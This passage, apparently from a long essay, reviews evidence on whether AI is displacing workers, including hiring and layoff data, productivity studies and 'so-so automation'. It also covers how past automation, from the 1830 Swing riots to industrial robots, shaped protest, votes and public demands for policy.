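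By contrast, a Statistics Canada study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The study used the national labor force survey from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29 in jobs open to AI substitution, the hiring rate fell from 3.2% to 3.0%. It fell further in jobs with little exposure to AI, from 4.0% to 3.3%.

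The hiring rate for coders looked worse, falling from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's co-authors, thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic and were correcting for it.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, uses the US government's monthly household survey to publish a regular tracker of whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast and whether workers in occupations exposed to AI are faring worse. *Milken-Harris Poll* (Kornbluh and Rodney, 2026) noted in May that the tracker's exposure measures were flat, within their historical range, or following trends that had already begun.

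| Data | Group | Change since late 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US payroll records | Ages 22–25 | Employment down 11% in exposed jobs, up 10% in others |
| French hiring records | Ages 21–29 | Permanent hires down 28% in most exposed jobs, 7.5% in least exposed |
| Canadian household survey | Ages 15–29 | Hiring rate down from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs open to substitution, 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure |
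| US household survey (Yale) | All workers | No clear break from earlier trends |

### Why the employment studies disagree

The Stanford and Yale results can both be right, because much of the disagreement comes from which workers they study. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds are less than 10% of employees, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. An 11% fall in that group is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. A tracker of unusual movement across the whole workforce could easily miss a change that small, particularly when it uses a household survey that reaches few people of one age in any one occupation.

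The Canadian results are harder to reconcile, because the Statistics Canada study does look at young people. The comparison group may explain part of the difference. Young Americans in less exposed jobs did well after 2022, so exposed jobs look bad beside them. Young Canadians in less exposed jobs did badly, and Mehdi points to US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth as other possible causes. If something unrelated to AI had hit Canadian shops and restaurants hard, exposed jobs would look healthy by comparison even if AI had eliminated some of them.

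The studies also classify jobs differently. The Canadian statisticians separate jobs in which AI can replace the worker from those in which it mainly helps, whereas the headline American figure is based on overall exposure to AI. The Canadian age band starts at 15, so it includes many students with part-time jobs, while the ADP sample contains only full-time employees.

None of these studies measures how well the AI does the work. Payroll data look the same whether a firm hires fewer trainees because its software is excellent or because it is cheap and barely adequate. The data therefore help show whether AI displaces workers, but provide little evidence about whether the AI replacing them is only so-so.

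In Asriyan and colleagues' model of junior work, junior pay falls to the cost of the machine. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find instead that pay has hardly changed, while the number of young employees has fallen. This looks more like Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that wages stay put and employers cut jobs. But as in Asriyan and colleagues' model, the people most affected are mostly newcomers rather than existing staff.

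### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The usual American count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. For 2025, employers gave AI as the reason for about 55,000 of about 1.2 million cuts, or under 5%.

This method relies on the reasons employers give for job cuts. Managers have an incentive to blame AI for cuts made for other reasons, because investors generally prefer a company that is becoming more efficient to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calls the AI explanation an excuse in Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mihov says an executive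 at one company that had cited AI told him they were "right-sizing" after taking on too many people. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that the first French redundancies attributed to AI were in finance and IT, and also warns that AI is sometimes a cover for other reasons.

At the Commonwealth Bank the union made the same accusation, that the bank had tried to "dress up job cuts as innovation". The bank's forecast gives this some support. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week take about 330 hours, the work of about nine full-time agents, but the bank cut 45 jobs. Either its calls took closer to 50 minutes, or it expected the bot to do other work as well, or the forecast justified only part of the cut. Information Age also reported that earlier that year the bank had been hiring more than 100 engineers in India to replace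 hundreds of Australians it had dismissed.

Still, the bank did install the bot. AI is often partly the reason for job cuts and partly an excuse, because a firm that already wants to cut costs may choose jobs that a machine could plausibly do. Counting announcements cannot separate the two.

Employers can also understate AI's role in job cuts. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, announced more than 500 job cuts and said its growing use of AI wasn't the cause. A company that expects bad publicity or trouble with a union has reason to say that even if it isn't true.

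The larger problem is that if AI mostly reduces hiring, as the American and French data suggest, layoff counts will miss its main effect. The 75,000 missing French hires exceed Challenger's count of AI-attributed layoffs in the United States for all of 2025, even though France has about a fifth of the population. The two figures measure different things, however, since one is a fall in hiring and the other a number of dismissals. Layoff counts can also miss outsourced workers. Klarna bought much of its customer service from other firms, so many of the agents its chatbot replaced were never on its payroll.

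Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and co-authors that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among exposed, college-educated workers in California. But on the whole, announced layoff figures are an unreliable measure of displacement, and I don't expect them to be consistently too high or too low. They are a better measure of what workers hear. A worker who reads that AI took her job may blame AI even if her employer cut it because it had hired too many people in 2021.

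### Productivity

If employers were replacing people with very good machines on a large scale, output per hour would be rising fast. American labor productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, according to Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In Feng's article he guesses that AI has added about half a percentage point in total over that time. Acemoglu forecast a gain of 0.55% over a decade, but in total factor productivity rather than output per hour, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If Furman is right, AI has already come close to Acemoglu's ten-year total, but the gain is still small.

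In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, however, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Mihov calculates that none of the productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity, which was falling by 2026.

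In February 2026, Ma reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, a prominent optimist, believed productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and the economy was starting to benefit from its AI investment (*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Productivity growth is erratic, so one year is limited evidence, and Mihov says that growth slowed again in 2026.

The boom in building data centers makes these numbers harder to interpret, because it raises output whether or not the AI works. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated its size in November with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. Spending on data centers and the equipment inside them has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But firms import about three-quarters of what they buy, so this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Share prices have risen with the boom,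 which leads people to spend more. Together, the data center spending and higher share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. These estimates exclude productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks have begun, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

If AI is displacing some workers while the AI boom employs others, the unemployment rate will understate the displacement. If the boom ended, many people would lose work because investment and share prices fell, rather than because AI replaced them. In Furman's model, the end of the boom lowers economic growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after.

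Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, conducted from late February to early April. Two-thirds used generative AI, but only 31% of those had already seen productivity gains. Firms expected larger gains and a moderate fall in employment within three years, but did not expect to cut their prices significantly.

That last answer deserves more attention because the productivity effect depends largely on lower prices. If French firms are right about their plans, much of the gain will stay with the firm or go to the employees who remain, and the people who weren't hired will get little of it. Firms may be wrong, because competition forces prices down whether or not managers plan it.

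*Firm Data on AI* reports similar results from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to American Action Forum's summary, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% of firms reported using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and over 80% had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

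Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and also found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' revenue and staffing figures showed. One possible reason, raised in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, is that some estimates assume workers put all the time they save to productive use, whereas an employee who finishes a report an hour early may just work less that afternoon.

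Baslandze and colleagues also find that the gains come mainly from new products and higher demand, and much less from cutting costs. This counts somewhat against the claim that employers are widely replacing staff with cheap, poor AI. Executives may prefer to describe themselves as innovators, which could bias the finding, but it fits employment data showing that few firms are dismissing people.

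### Do the gains arrive late?

Economists who expect much larger gains have a good explanation for the small ones. When a firm adopts a technology like AI, it has to retrain people, reorganize departments and clean up its data. This work costs money now, and the accounts don't include its results in output. Suppose a firm has 100 employees producing 100 units a year, and it takes ten of them off production for a year to rebuild its processes around AI. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 are back in production and make 115 units, so measured productivity jumps by 28%. The true gain is 15%. A graph of measured productivity over time is therefore shaped like a J.

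A May post on Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, illustrated this J-curve using earlier work by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. According to the post, the large AI companies committed about $300 billion to investment in 2025, which has already pushed up the price of memory chips and, through them, consumer electronics. So households may be paying for AI before they get much from it.

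Furman thinks firms are at different stages of adopting AI. Some have assigned many people to figure out how to use it and are less productive for now. Most have not used it on any real scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He expects the rest to catch up even if the models stop improving, because firms use only a small part of what today's models can do. He forecasts that annual productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%.

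I think this is a good reason not to extrapolate from the small gains so far, but it is weaker evidence that large gains are coming, because a firm at the bottom of the J-curve and a firm that has bought a mediocre product have similar accounts. We could distinguish them by seeing whether early adopters pull ahead once they finish reorganizing. Furman's 10% is a sign that some do, but it is his rough guess.

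### Which AI deserves the label "so-so"

Small productivity gains don't prove that AI is a so-so technology. In Acemoglu's formula, the same small gain can come from automating many tasks with small savings on each or a few tasks with large savings on each. If AI had taken over, say, 10% of all work in under four years, the effect should be visible in total employment, unless workers had moved to new tasks remarkably smoothly. The employment data and surveys both suggest that AI's overall effects have been small mainly because firms haven't used it much.

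Among particular jobs, telephone support is the best candidate for the label "so-so". A voice bot has to handle callers who are confused, angry or in an unusual situation, and a firm can save a little on each call while callers deal with the bot's failures. The Commonwealth Bank's bot was worse than so-so, since it apparently saved nothing. If Klarna's figures are right, its text chat bot lowered quality somewhat but saved a lot, which makes it a cheap product more than a marginal one.

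Junior coding and office analysis probably aren't cases of AI replacing workers badly either. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground while experienced colleagues have kept their jobs, as one would expect if senior people, who can catch AI's mistakes, now use it for work they used to give to juniors. OpenAI's researchers value their agents so highly that the savings there can hardly be small, though an AI company is an unusual employer. The harm to beginners may still be serious, because productive automation can also eliminate entry-level jobs.

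Translation and word processing top the French list of exposed occupations. Software costs almost nothing per page, so even a poor translation may save a client nearly the whole fee. Replacing a translator can therefore be very profitable when the software does worse work than a human, and it leaves the translator no better off.

In other jobs, AI does only one task among many. Mihov's example is radiology, where AI reads scans well and hospitals want more radiologists than before because each can handle more images. Developments Today's *A prominent AI skeptic has not changed his core view* attributes a similar argument to Acemoglu. He points out that an x-ray technician also takes patients' histories and manages records, and he expects agents to take over parts of jobs more than whole ones. Agents have improved so quickly in 2026 that this argument is more likely to hold now than over the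 next few years.

Current evidence suggests that AI that performs worse than people is fairly common in customer service, while so-so automation, which replaces workers with little gain in productivity, is less common and may be temporary because AI is getting cheaper. The people who have lost most so far are young job applicants rather than dismissed workers, and there are too few of them to move the unemployment rate. Past automation changed votes when it eliminated factory jobs in particular towns, where everyone could see the losses.

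## How past automation changed votes and provoked protest

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent, in southeast England, began attacking threshing machines. By 1832 more than 3,000 riots had broken out across 45 counties. Historians call them the Captain Swing riots, after the fictional leader whose name appeared on threatening letters. Rioters set fires, looted and fought the authorities. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Economists have since used the riots to measure how much unrest new machines can provoke.

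### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Laborers threshed grain by hand, beating it with a flail to loosen it from the husk, and this work could provide up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020) estimate in *Rage against the Machines* that a horse-powered threshing machine raised output per worker fivefold and a water-powered one tenfold. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment was about the same in both.

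Threshing machines raised output per worker fivefold, but they may have saved much less money than that suggests, which would make them closer to so-so automation. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, and farmers could thresh oats and barley more cheaply by hand, so the machines paid only on wheat. Any gains went to landowners as profit. The machines also created almost no skilled work, because women and boys could run them with a few horses. Laborers were therefore displaced with very little to offset the loss.

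Caprettini and Voth located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale with a thresher, and by reading official surveys of farming. Across 9,674 parishes, at least one riot broke out in 26.1% of those with a machine and 13.6% of those without.

That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, or some local hardship may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as what economists call an instrument. Farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to how angry the laborers were. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with none. Before 1830, soil type made no difference to unrest.

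The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The simple comparison gives about 0.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, but the soil method gives 6.4. Part of the gap arises because newspapers mentioned few of the machines in use. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a thresher in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine probably stands for several. The larger estimate is still hard to take literally, because it implies that machines caused about 0.40 riots in the average parish (0.062 recorded machines × 6.4), which had only 0.308. At the lower end of that estimate's margin of error, machines would account for about two-thirds of the riots, compared with only 8% under the simple comparison.

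Laborers also had other reasons to protest in 1830. The harvest was poor, news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived, and landowners had enclosed common land where families used to graze animals. The link between machines and riots was stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. It was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where a laborer who lost his winter work could leave for a factory. Caprettini and Voth call these two comparisons suggestive, since the soil method doesn't work well on smaller groups of parishes. The results fit the economic theory that a machine's harm depends heavily on what other work is available.

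### Robots and the 2016 US election

Industrial robots may have changed how some Americans voted, though Americans did not riot over them. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compares how counties voted in the presidential elections of 2012 and 2016. It uses a measure of exposure to robots that Acemoglu and Restrepo devised to study the effect of robots on jobs. The measure multiplies the number of robots that American firms in each industry added per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015 by that industry's share of local jobs, then adds up the results.

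If car makers added 10 robots per thousand workers and every other industry added 0.1, a place with 9% of its jobs in car making would have an exposure of about 1.0 (0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 0.1), and a place with 2% would have about 0.3. These are close to the real figures for counties at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure, 0.99 and 0.33. The measure assumes that local car plants automated at the same pace as car plants nationally, because nobody counted the robots in each town.

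The Republican share of the two-party vote rose by an extra 1.3 percentage points in the more exposed of two such counties. That gap could reflect trade, because Chinese imports also hurt manufacturing towns. But the places most exposed to robots overlap only partly with those most exposed to imports, so researchers can estimate the two effects separately. When Frey and colleagues added controls for Chinese imports, offshorable jobs and routine work, the estimated effect of robots hardly changed. When they compared only counties within the same state, the estimate fell by more than half.

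Their preferred estimate uses each area's 1980 mix of industries as an instrument, because a recent local slump can't have changed it. The estimated difference between the two counties is about 0.9 points, compared with an average county shift of 5.9 points toward the Republicans. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, becomes too weak to be informative once all the controls are included.

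Frey and colleagues also calculated how the 2016 election would have gone if robot exposure had grown far less. With growth 95% lower, Hillary Clinton wins Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency. But that result depends on Pennsylvania, which she wins by 0.01% of the vote, or several hundred ballots out of about six million. With growth 75% lower, Donald Trump loses Michigan and Wisconsin but still wins the presidency. In an election that close, any factor that shifted the vote by a fraction of a point could have been decisive, so the calculation is weak evidence of how much robots mattered compared with everything else.

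A single election also can't show whether voters were turning to the nationalist right or voting against the party in power. Democrats had held the White House for eight years, and voters in struggling places often punish incumbents of any party. Comparing many elections across many countries is a better test.

### The radical right in Western Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, studied 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They calculated exposure to robots for 192 regions much as the American researchers did. Their instrument was the pace at which the same industries adopted robots in the other countries, which local politics is unlikely to have affected. More exposed regions moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties. The comparison is between regions in the same country at the same election, so a national mood or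 an unpopular government can't explain the shift.

Anelli and colleagues also wanted to know which individuals were exposed to automation. A person's current job is a poor guide, because a car worker who lost his job to a robot and became a janitor would look safe from automation in a survey. They therefore used records from the early 1990s to estimate which job someone of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. They weighted each possible job by how easily machines could do it, and multiplied the result by the national pace of robot adoption.

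The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), applies this measure to 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. A person at the 75th percentile of exposure was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than a person at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers work. This is a large effect, because average support for those parties in the sample was only about 5%. The effect remains after controls for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization.

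The European measure of exposure includes people who would once have found a good factory job but never got the chance. Anelli and colleagues also cite German evidence that robots mostly closed off manufacturing jobs to newcomers, while business services expanded. So missing out on jobs can apparently change people's votes too, even when nobody is dismissed. This is relevant to AI, which has so far reduced hiring of young people more than it has caused layoffs.

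Exposure to automation brought left-wing parties no gain, and mainstream left parties may have lost support, even though other researchers have found that workers in automatable jobs want the government to do more to reduce inequality. Anelli and colleagues offer several explanations. Governments short of money could not credibly promise compensation, especially after the financial crisis, and the main left and right parties had converged on welfare policy. Radical-right parties promised to protect the nation from distant forces of every kind, and some on that side proposed taxing firms that adopt robots. Unions, which used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties, had weakened, partly because of automation. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspected union decline was at least part of the reason, and that the team was collecting data to test this.

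Colantone told Bocconi that he saw one reason for optimism. Import competition destroyed whole industrial districts, but firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and make money that governments could use to help people who lose out. So-so automation would produce much less of it.

### Winners, and people who fear decline

Most workers exposed to computers at work did not lose their jobs, and many did well. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, follows British workers over time using data on digitalization in their industries, and focuses on skilled employees whose gains were "limited but steady". Anelli and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, report that educated employees in industries that used information technology heavily became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. Workers who lost out moved toward UKIP, which campaigned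 to leave the European Union.

British workers who gained modestly from automation became more favorable to an established party as a result, so automation can create voters who are content with it even if it doesn't make them rich. If AI helps experienced staff while closing entry-level jobs, as the American payroll data suggest, the staff who benefit will probably outnumber the young people who miss out, and they are also more likely to vote.

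Fear of losing status seems to affect votes more than hardship itself. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute, summarizes a European study by Im and co-authors in which the radical right did best among people who were just about managing and expected to lose status. People already in hardship were more likely to withdraw from politics. The institute cautions that it is hard to measure how people perceive the risk. If the pattern holds for AI, the most politically active group will be employees who expect to lose their jobs, as Sterri and Skjelbred's argument about expected automation requires, while people who have already lost their jobs may vote less.

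### What votes can't reveal about motives

The American study shows that counties with more robots moved further toward Trump, but not which voters changed their minds. They may have been displaced workers, shopkeepers who lost customers, or parents worried about their children. Part of the shift may also have come from Democrats who stayed home.

Individual data reduce this problem without removing it. Two men of the same age and education in the same region get the same European exposure score, even if a robot took one man's job and the other man has never encountered one. The score therefore identifies the type of person robots tend to harm, and such people may also have moved right for other reasons. Hostility to immigrants may be one such reason, but if losing good jobs makes people more hostile, controlling for hostility also removes some of automation's effect.

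Researchers disagree about how automation changes votes. One popular theory is that economic threat makes people more authoritarian, which leads them to support the radical right. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) tested this with a British panel survey of the same people from 1991 to 2008, and found that routine workers did not become significantly more authoritarian. They may have switched parties while keeping their values, perhaps because the parties had changed.

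A vote also doesn't show whom the voter blames. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a review of research on technology and political behavior, Gallego and Kurer (2022) argue that voters may blame the wrong causes for economic change and so support policies that don't fit the problem. Experiments can test this directly because the researcher chooses which cause of a layoff people hear about.

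But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because many voters did see machines as part of the problem. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, in which 35% gave replacement by technology as a reason and 32% gave jobs going overseas. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. Yet no major candidate in 2016 offered to do anything about machines replacing workers. Trump campaigned loudly on trade and immigration but barely mentioned technology.

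### What became of the machines

Before the Industrial Revolution, according to Frey and colleagues, governments frequently banned labor-saving technology because they feared unrest. Britain was the first country to side consistently with machine owners. When textile workers known as Luddites broke machinery between 1811 and 1813, the government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's forces in the Peninsula in 1808. Workers also petitioned Parliament against machines, without success. Their complaint was reasonable, since between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% while real wages rose by only 14% and working hours grew longer.

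The Swing rioters did no better in the short run. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, reported that in the riot areas farmers adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterward and patenting slowed. The published paper's abstract and conclusions leave this finding out, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, violence slowed the spread of machines by making them a riskier purchase, whereas the law had not slowed it.

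The riots may have had a larger effect on parliamentary reform. Other economists have used the same riot data to study the Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the right to vote, and Caprettini and Voth credit the unrest with ushering in a period of reform. This is the closest historical parallel to the idea that anger about losing jobs to AI could increase support for AI safety, because anger about machines frightened the people in power into a change that had nothing to do with machines. But parliamentary reform already had a large organized movement behind it, and ministers feared a revolution. Governments today have little reason to fear one from workers who lose their jobs to AI.

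Ports are the usual example of workers winning rules on machines. In 1960 the longshoremen's union on the US Pacific coast signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, which let employers bring in new equipment in exchange for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have pushed for limits instead. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they won a contract that keeps a ban on fully automated terminals.

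These agreements govern the technology itself, and the Pacific one shaped work on the docks for years, but they arose in unusual conditions. A few thousand dockworkers can stop a large share of a country's trade, and shipping companies can't move the harbor elsewhere. Mechanized cargo handling also saved so much money that Pacific employers could afford to buy the union's consent. Call center workers have none of these advantages, because their work can move to another country in weeks and a so-so chatbot saves too little to pay for a settlement. Both agreements are also contracts covering a single industry, and neither limits what engineers may invent.

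On this record, backlash against automation has more often helped challengers and nationalists than produced lasting rules on machines. The evidence on votes is better than the evidence on rules. Economists in these studies measured votes across thousands of places but did not count laws or contracts, and a rule in one trade would not show up in election results.

### Whether AI is different

Most voters never see the industrial robots that work inside factories, but everyone has heard of AI, and people talk to it when they call the bank. Employers also now cite AI when they announce layoffs, which they rarely did with robots. If voters blamed trade and immigration for lost jobs partly because they didn't see the robots, AI should get more of the blame than robots did.

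*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) notes that Andrew Yang built his 2020 presidential campaign around technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. He ran before ChatGPT existed, so his failure may say more about timing than about the issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in three countries on why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue.

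AI also differs from earlier automation in reaching graduates, who mostly benefited before. Computers had already replaced many bookkeepers and telephone operators, and routine white-collar jobs were among those that earlier waves hurt most, according to the Institute for the Future of Work. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, expects AI to divide people with the same level of skill into winners and losers, whereas earlier technology divided the more skilled from the less skilled.

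Antoniades and colleagues applied the research design used for robots to AI in US counties between 2020 and 2024, and found the opposite result. They measured how much AI-related vacancies tightened each local job market. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points, with larger gains in Republican-leaning counties than in Democratic strongholds. They attribute the gains to moderates who rewarded a good local economy and to educated workers moving in.

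This evidence comes from an AI hiring boom, so it reveals very little about displacement. AI's share of vacancies typically rose by only about 0.1%, which makes 3.4 points a surprisingly large effect. The researchers control for many local changes and use the 2016 and 2020 elections as a check, but AI vacancies may still partly be a marker of prosperous places that were diverging politically for other reasons. Because a Democrat was president, the result can't show whether AI helps the left or whether any boom helps the party in office.

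Exposure to AI is also a weaker measure of harm than exposure to robots was, because AI assists many of the people whose work it can do. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that people in more exposed occupations in Western Europe were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Many of them expect AI to raise their earnings. But *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which covers 26 European countries, reports more support for the radical right among exposed workers.

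The two studies measure exposure differently, which may explain some of the conflict. The second compares the tasks in each occupation with what patents describe, and its survey data predate ChatGPT. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* suggests that the result also depends on whether AI complements the worker. When it does, exposure lowers support for right-wing populists. Most of Lall's exposed workers may expect AI to help them.

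Asking people whether they expect to lose out avoids some of this ambiguity. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) analyzed a survey conducted in 27 countries in October and November 2022. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought that a robot, software or AI would probably replace them within five years. Graduates who thought so were about 3 points more likely than other graduates to support the populist right and about 2 points less likely to support the left, though the second difference could be due to chance. Among people without degrees, there were no significant differences. These results are correlations, and pessimistic people may be more likely both to expect replacement and to support populist parties. The study provides no evidence that educated workers who feel threatened turn to parties of the left.

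In the United States, exposed workers live mostly in Democratic areas. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, mainly because of where office jobs are rather than people's political beliefs. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, reach the same conclusion about AI use at work, but found that a partisan difference had emerged in how people see the risk of being displaced by AI. Supporters of the two parties saw about the same risk through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened by early 2026. Muro and colleagues think the most Democratic counties could have some of the angriest voters on AI, and the 2026 midterms were the first national election in which that anger could show.

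Geography may also limit the anger. Robots hit some places far harder than others, but exposure to AI is much more even. By Muro and colleagues' measure, it ranges from about 10% in the least exposed states to 17% in the most exposed. The most exposed places include Manhattan, San Francisco and Seattle, where someone who loses an office job has many other employers nearby. In 1830, a threshing machine near a manufacturing town was much less likely to provoke a riot because the laborers could leave. Office workers in big cities can also move to other employers, unless AI reaches most of those employers at about the same time.

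## Survey experiments on whom people blame and what they ask for

Unlike votes, survey experiments can show whom people blame for a lost job and what they want the government to do about it. Researchers randomly assign people to read different accounts of the same layoff, then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, differences larger than sampling error can be attributed to the accounts.

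These experiments provide evidence on whether the public blames AI for lost jobs and whether that blame becomes a demand for rules on AI, two steps in the political claim. But they measure how reading a page of text affects opinions within minutes, and someone who has spent a year looking for work may react quite differently.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines did

When interviewers for the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters, asked for the most important problem facing the country, only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Wu (2021) used the same survey in *Misattributed blame?* to find out what workers in automatable jobs objected to instead.

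Wu scored each worker's occupation from 0 (computers can't do it) to 1 (computers could do all of it), and controlled for party, education, income, nationalism and several other traits. Compared with workers at the bottom of the scale, those at the top had about 58% higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration, and about 38% higher odds on free trade agreements. The link also held among workers in industries that don't compete with imports. Those workers have little to fear from trade, so self-interest doesn't explain their hostility to it well. Wu concludes that people threatened by machines blame foreigners.

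This part of the evidence is correlational, and people in automatable jobs may differ from other workers in ways the survey didn't record. Wu later tested the same question with an experiment in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023), in which some people read direct cues about technology displacing workers. Republicans who read them became more likely to want tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats became more likely to want higher tariffs. Both groups remained reluctant to support limits on the technology.

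Correcting people's beliefs about what threatens jobs doesn't seem to redirect their anger. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three studies in which some Americans read evidence that automation threatened far more jobs than trade or immigration did. None of the studies changed people's views on trade or immigration, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Another American study told people the odds that a machine would take their own job. This also had little effect on their politics, according to *Politics and perceptions of automation risk*, a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work.

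Zhang's null result and Wu's shifts could both be right. If a story about robots moves Republicans toward one policy and Democrats toward another, the overall average can stay nearly flat. Neither researcher found that hearing about automation made people want to restrain it, which the fourth step of the claim requires.

All of this work concerns robots and software from before ChatGPT. Wu argued that politicians preferred to attack globalization partly because automation gave them no group to blame. With AI, they can blame a few famous companies and their well-known executives.

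### The cause of the layoff and the remedy

In an experiment published in 2020, Di Tella and Rodrik told different groups of Americans that layoffs were caused by offshoring, technological change, a shift in demand or bad management. Participants then chose between no government action, payments to the workers and protection from imports. Demand for import protection was highest when the cause was offshoring, but technological change raised it too, even though tariffs don't stop companies from replacing workers with machines.

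Bad management was the only cause that made people more willing to compensate the workers. A company that replaces competent staff with a poor chatbot could easily look badly managed. If the public sees it that way, it would naturally ask for severance pay rather than AI policy.

Voters may prefer tariffs because they misunderstand the economy. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, propose another explanation. They assume that many voters want their country to be self-sufficient. To them, a tariff both protects jobs and reduces dependence on foreigners, while a limit on robots protects jobs but holds back an industry in which the United States is strong. These voters therefore prefer tariffs when jobs go abroad, and payments to those who lose out when an American machine takes the jobs.

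Chaudoin and Mangini wrote a realistic news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan and showed it to 3,154 Americans in September and October 2020. The second page came in four versions, in which the jobs went overseas, to another American state, to machines developed by American firms, or to machines developed by firms in Europe and Asia. Readers then rated three federal responses from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and rules limiting companies' ability to replace workers with automation.

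Offshoring raised total support for the three responses by about 10 points out of a possible 300, compared with a move to another state. Neither kind of automation raised it. But the mix of support changed as the theory predicts. After layoffs caused by American machines, readers leaned more toward benefits and less toward limits on the technology. Describing the machines as foreign shifted them back toward limits.

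That result is awkward for the hopeful version of the claim, because the firms with the most capable AI systems are American. In the country whose laws matter most to frontier developers, voters who want self-sufficiency therefore have a reason to protect the technology and compensate the workers. Elsewhere, the same motive should make voters readier to restrict AI, as when an Australian bank replaces Australians with a system built in California. Chaudoin and Mangini also predict that an influx of foreign technology would make American nationalists want limits on all automation, including domestic automation. The use of strong Chinese models in American offices would test that prediction.

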